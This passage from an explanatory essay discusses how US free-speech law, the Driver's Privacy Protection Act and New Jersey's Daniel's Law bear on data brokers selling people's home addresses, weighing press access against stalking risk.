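American publishers have strong legal grounds for opposing limits on what they can sell. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court treated creating and distributing information as speech, and struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale of doctors' prescribing records for marketing. A people-search site can argue that an address in a public file is a fact like any other, and that if the government can stop a company from repeating it, it might next stop a newspaper from doing so.

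In 2023 Senators Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz proposed letting members of Congress remove information about themselves and their families from some websites and brokers' databases. According to Sherman, 54 civil society groups opposed the proposal because reporters and watchdogs use such information to check whether politicians obey the law. The groups also said that existing laws against stalking and assault made much of the proposal unnecessary.

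Sherman supports public access to records but disagrees with that last argument, because stalking law has not prevented decades of attacks in which people bought a victim's address. He also rejects the claim that a digital profile is the same as the paper files it came from, since brokers charge for the work of combining them. The practical obscurity of those files once gave people some safety, and a law could limit digital collection and sale without closing the files themselves. Sherman expects AI companies to keep lobbying for the right to copy public information, because they need it to train their models.

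Congress has already restricted access to one kind of public record to protect people from stalkers. In 1989 a stalker killed the actress Rebecca Schaeffer after a private detective obtained her address from California's motor vehicle records. The Driver's Privacy Protection Act of 1994 now limits the release of personal details from such records to listed purposes. Courts, insurers and process servers can still use the records, but reporters lost a convenient source.

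A New Jersey case shows how narrow a legal limit can be. A journalist discovered that New Brunswick's police director lived more than two hours' drive away, and wanted to publish the director's exact address as proof. In 2025 the state's Supreme Court ruled that Daniel's Law could prevent this. The journalist could still name the town, which was enough to show readers that the director lived far from the city. The house number would have added little to the story, but a violent person would need it.

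The public has more reason to know the police director's address than Adler's. Yet Daniel's Law protects his, while in most states a site can sell hers to anyone who pays. The free-speech argument better supports an exception for reporting on officials than the open sale of private people's addresses. Legislators who restricted those sales would still have to decide what a man looking for his sister must prove before a site could sell him her address.
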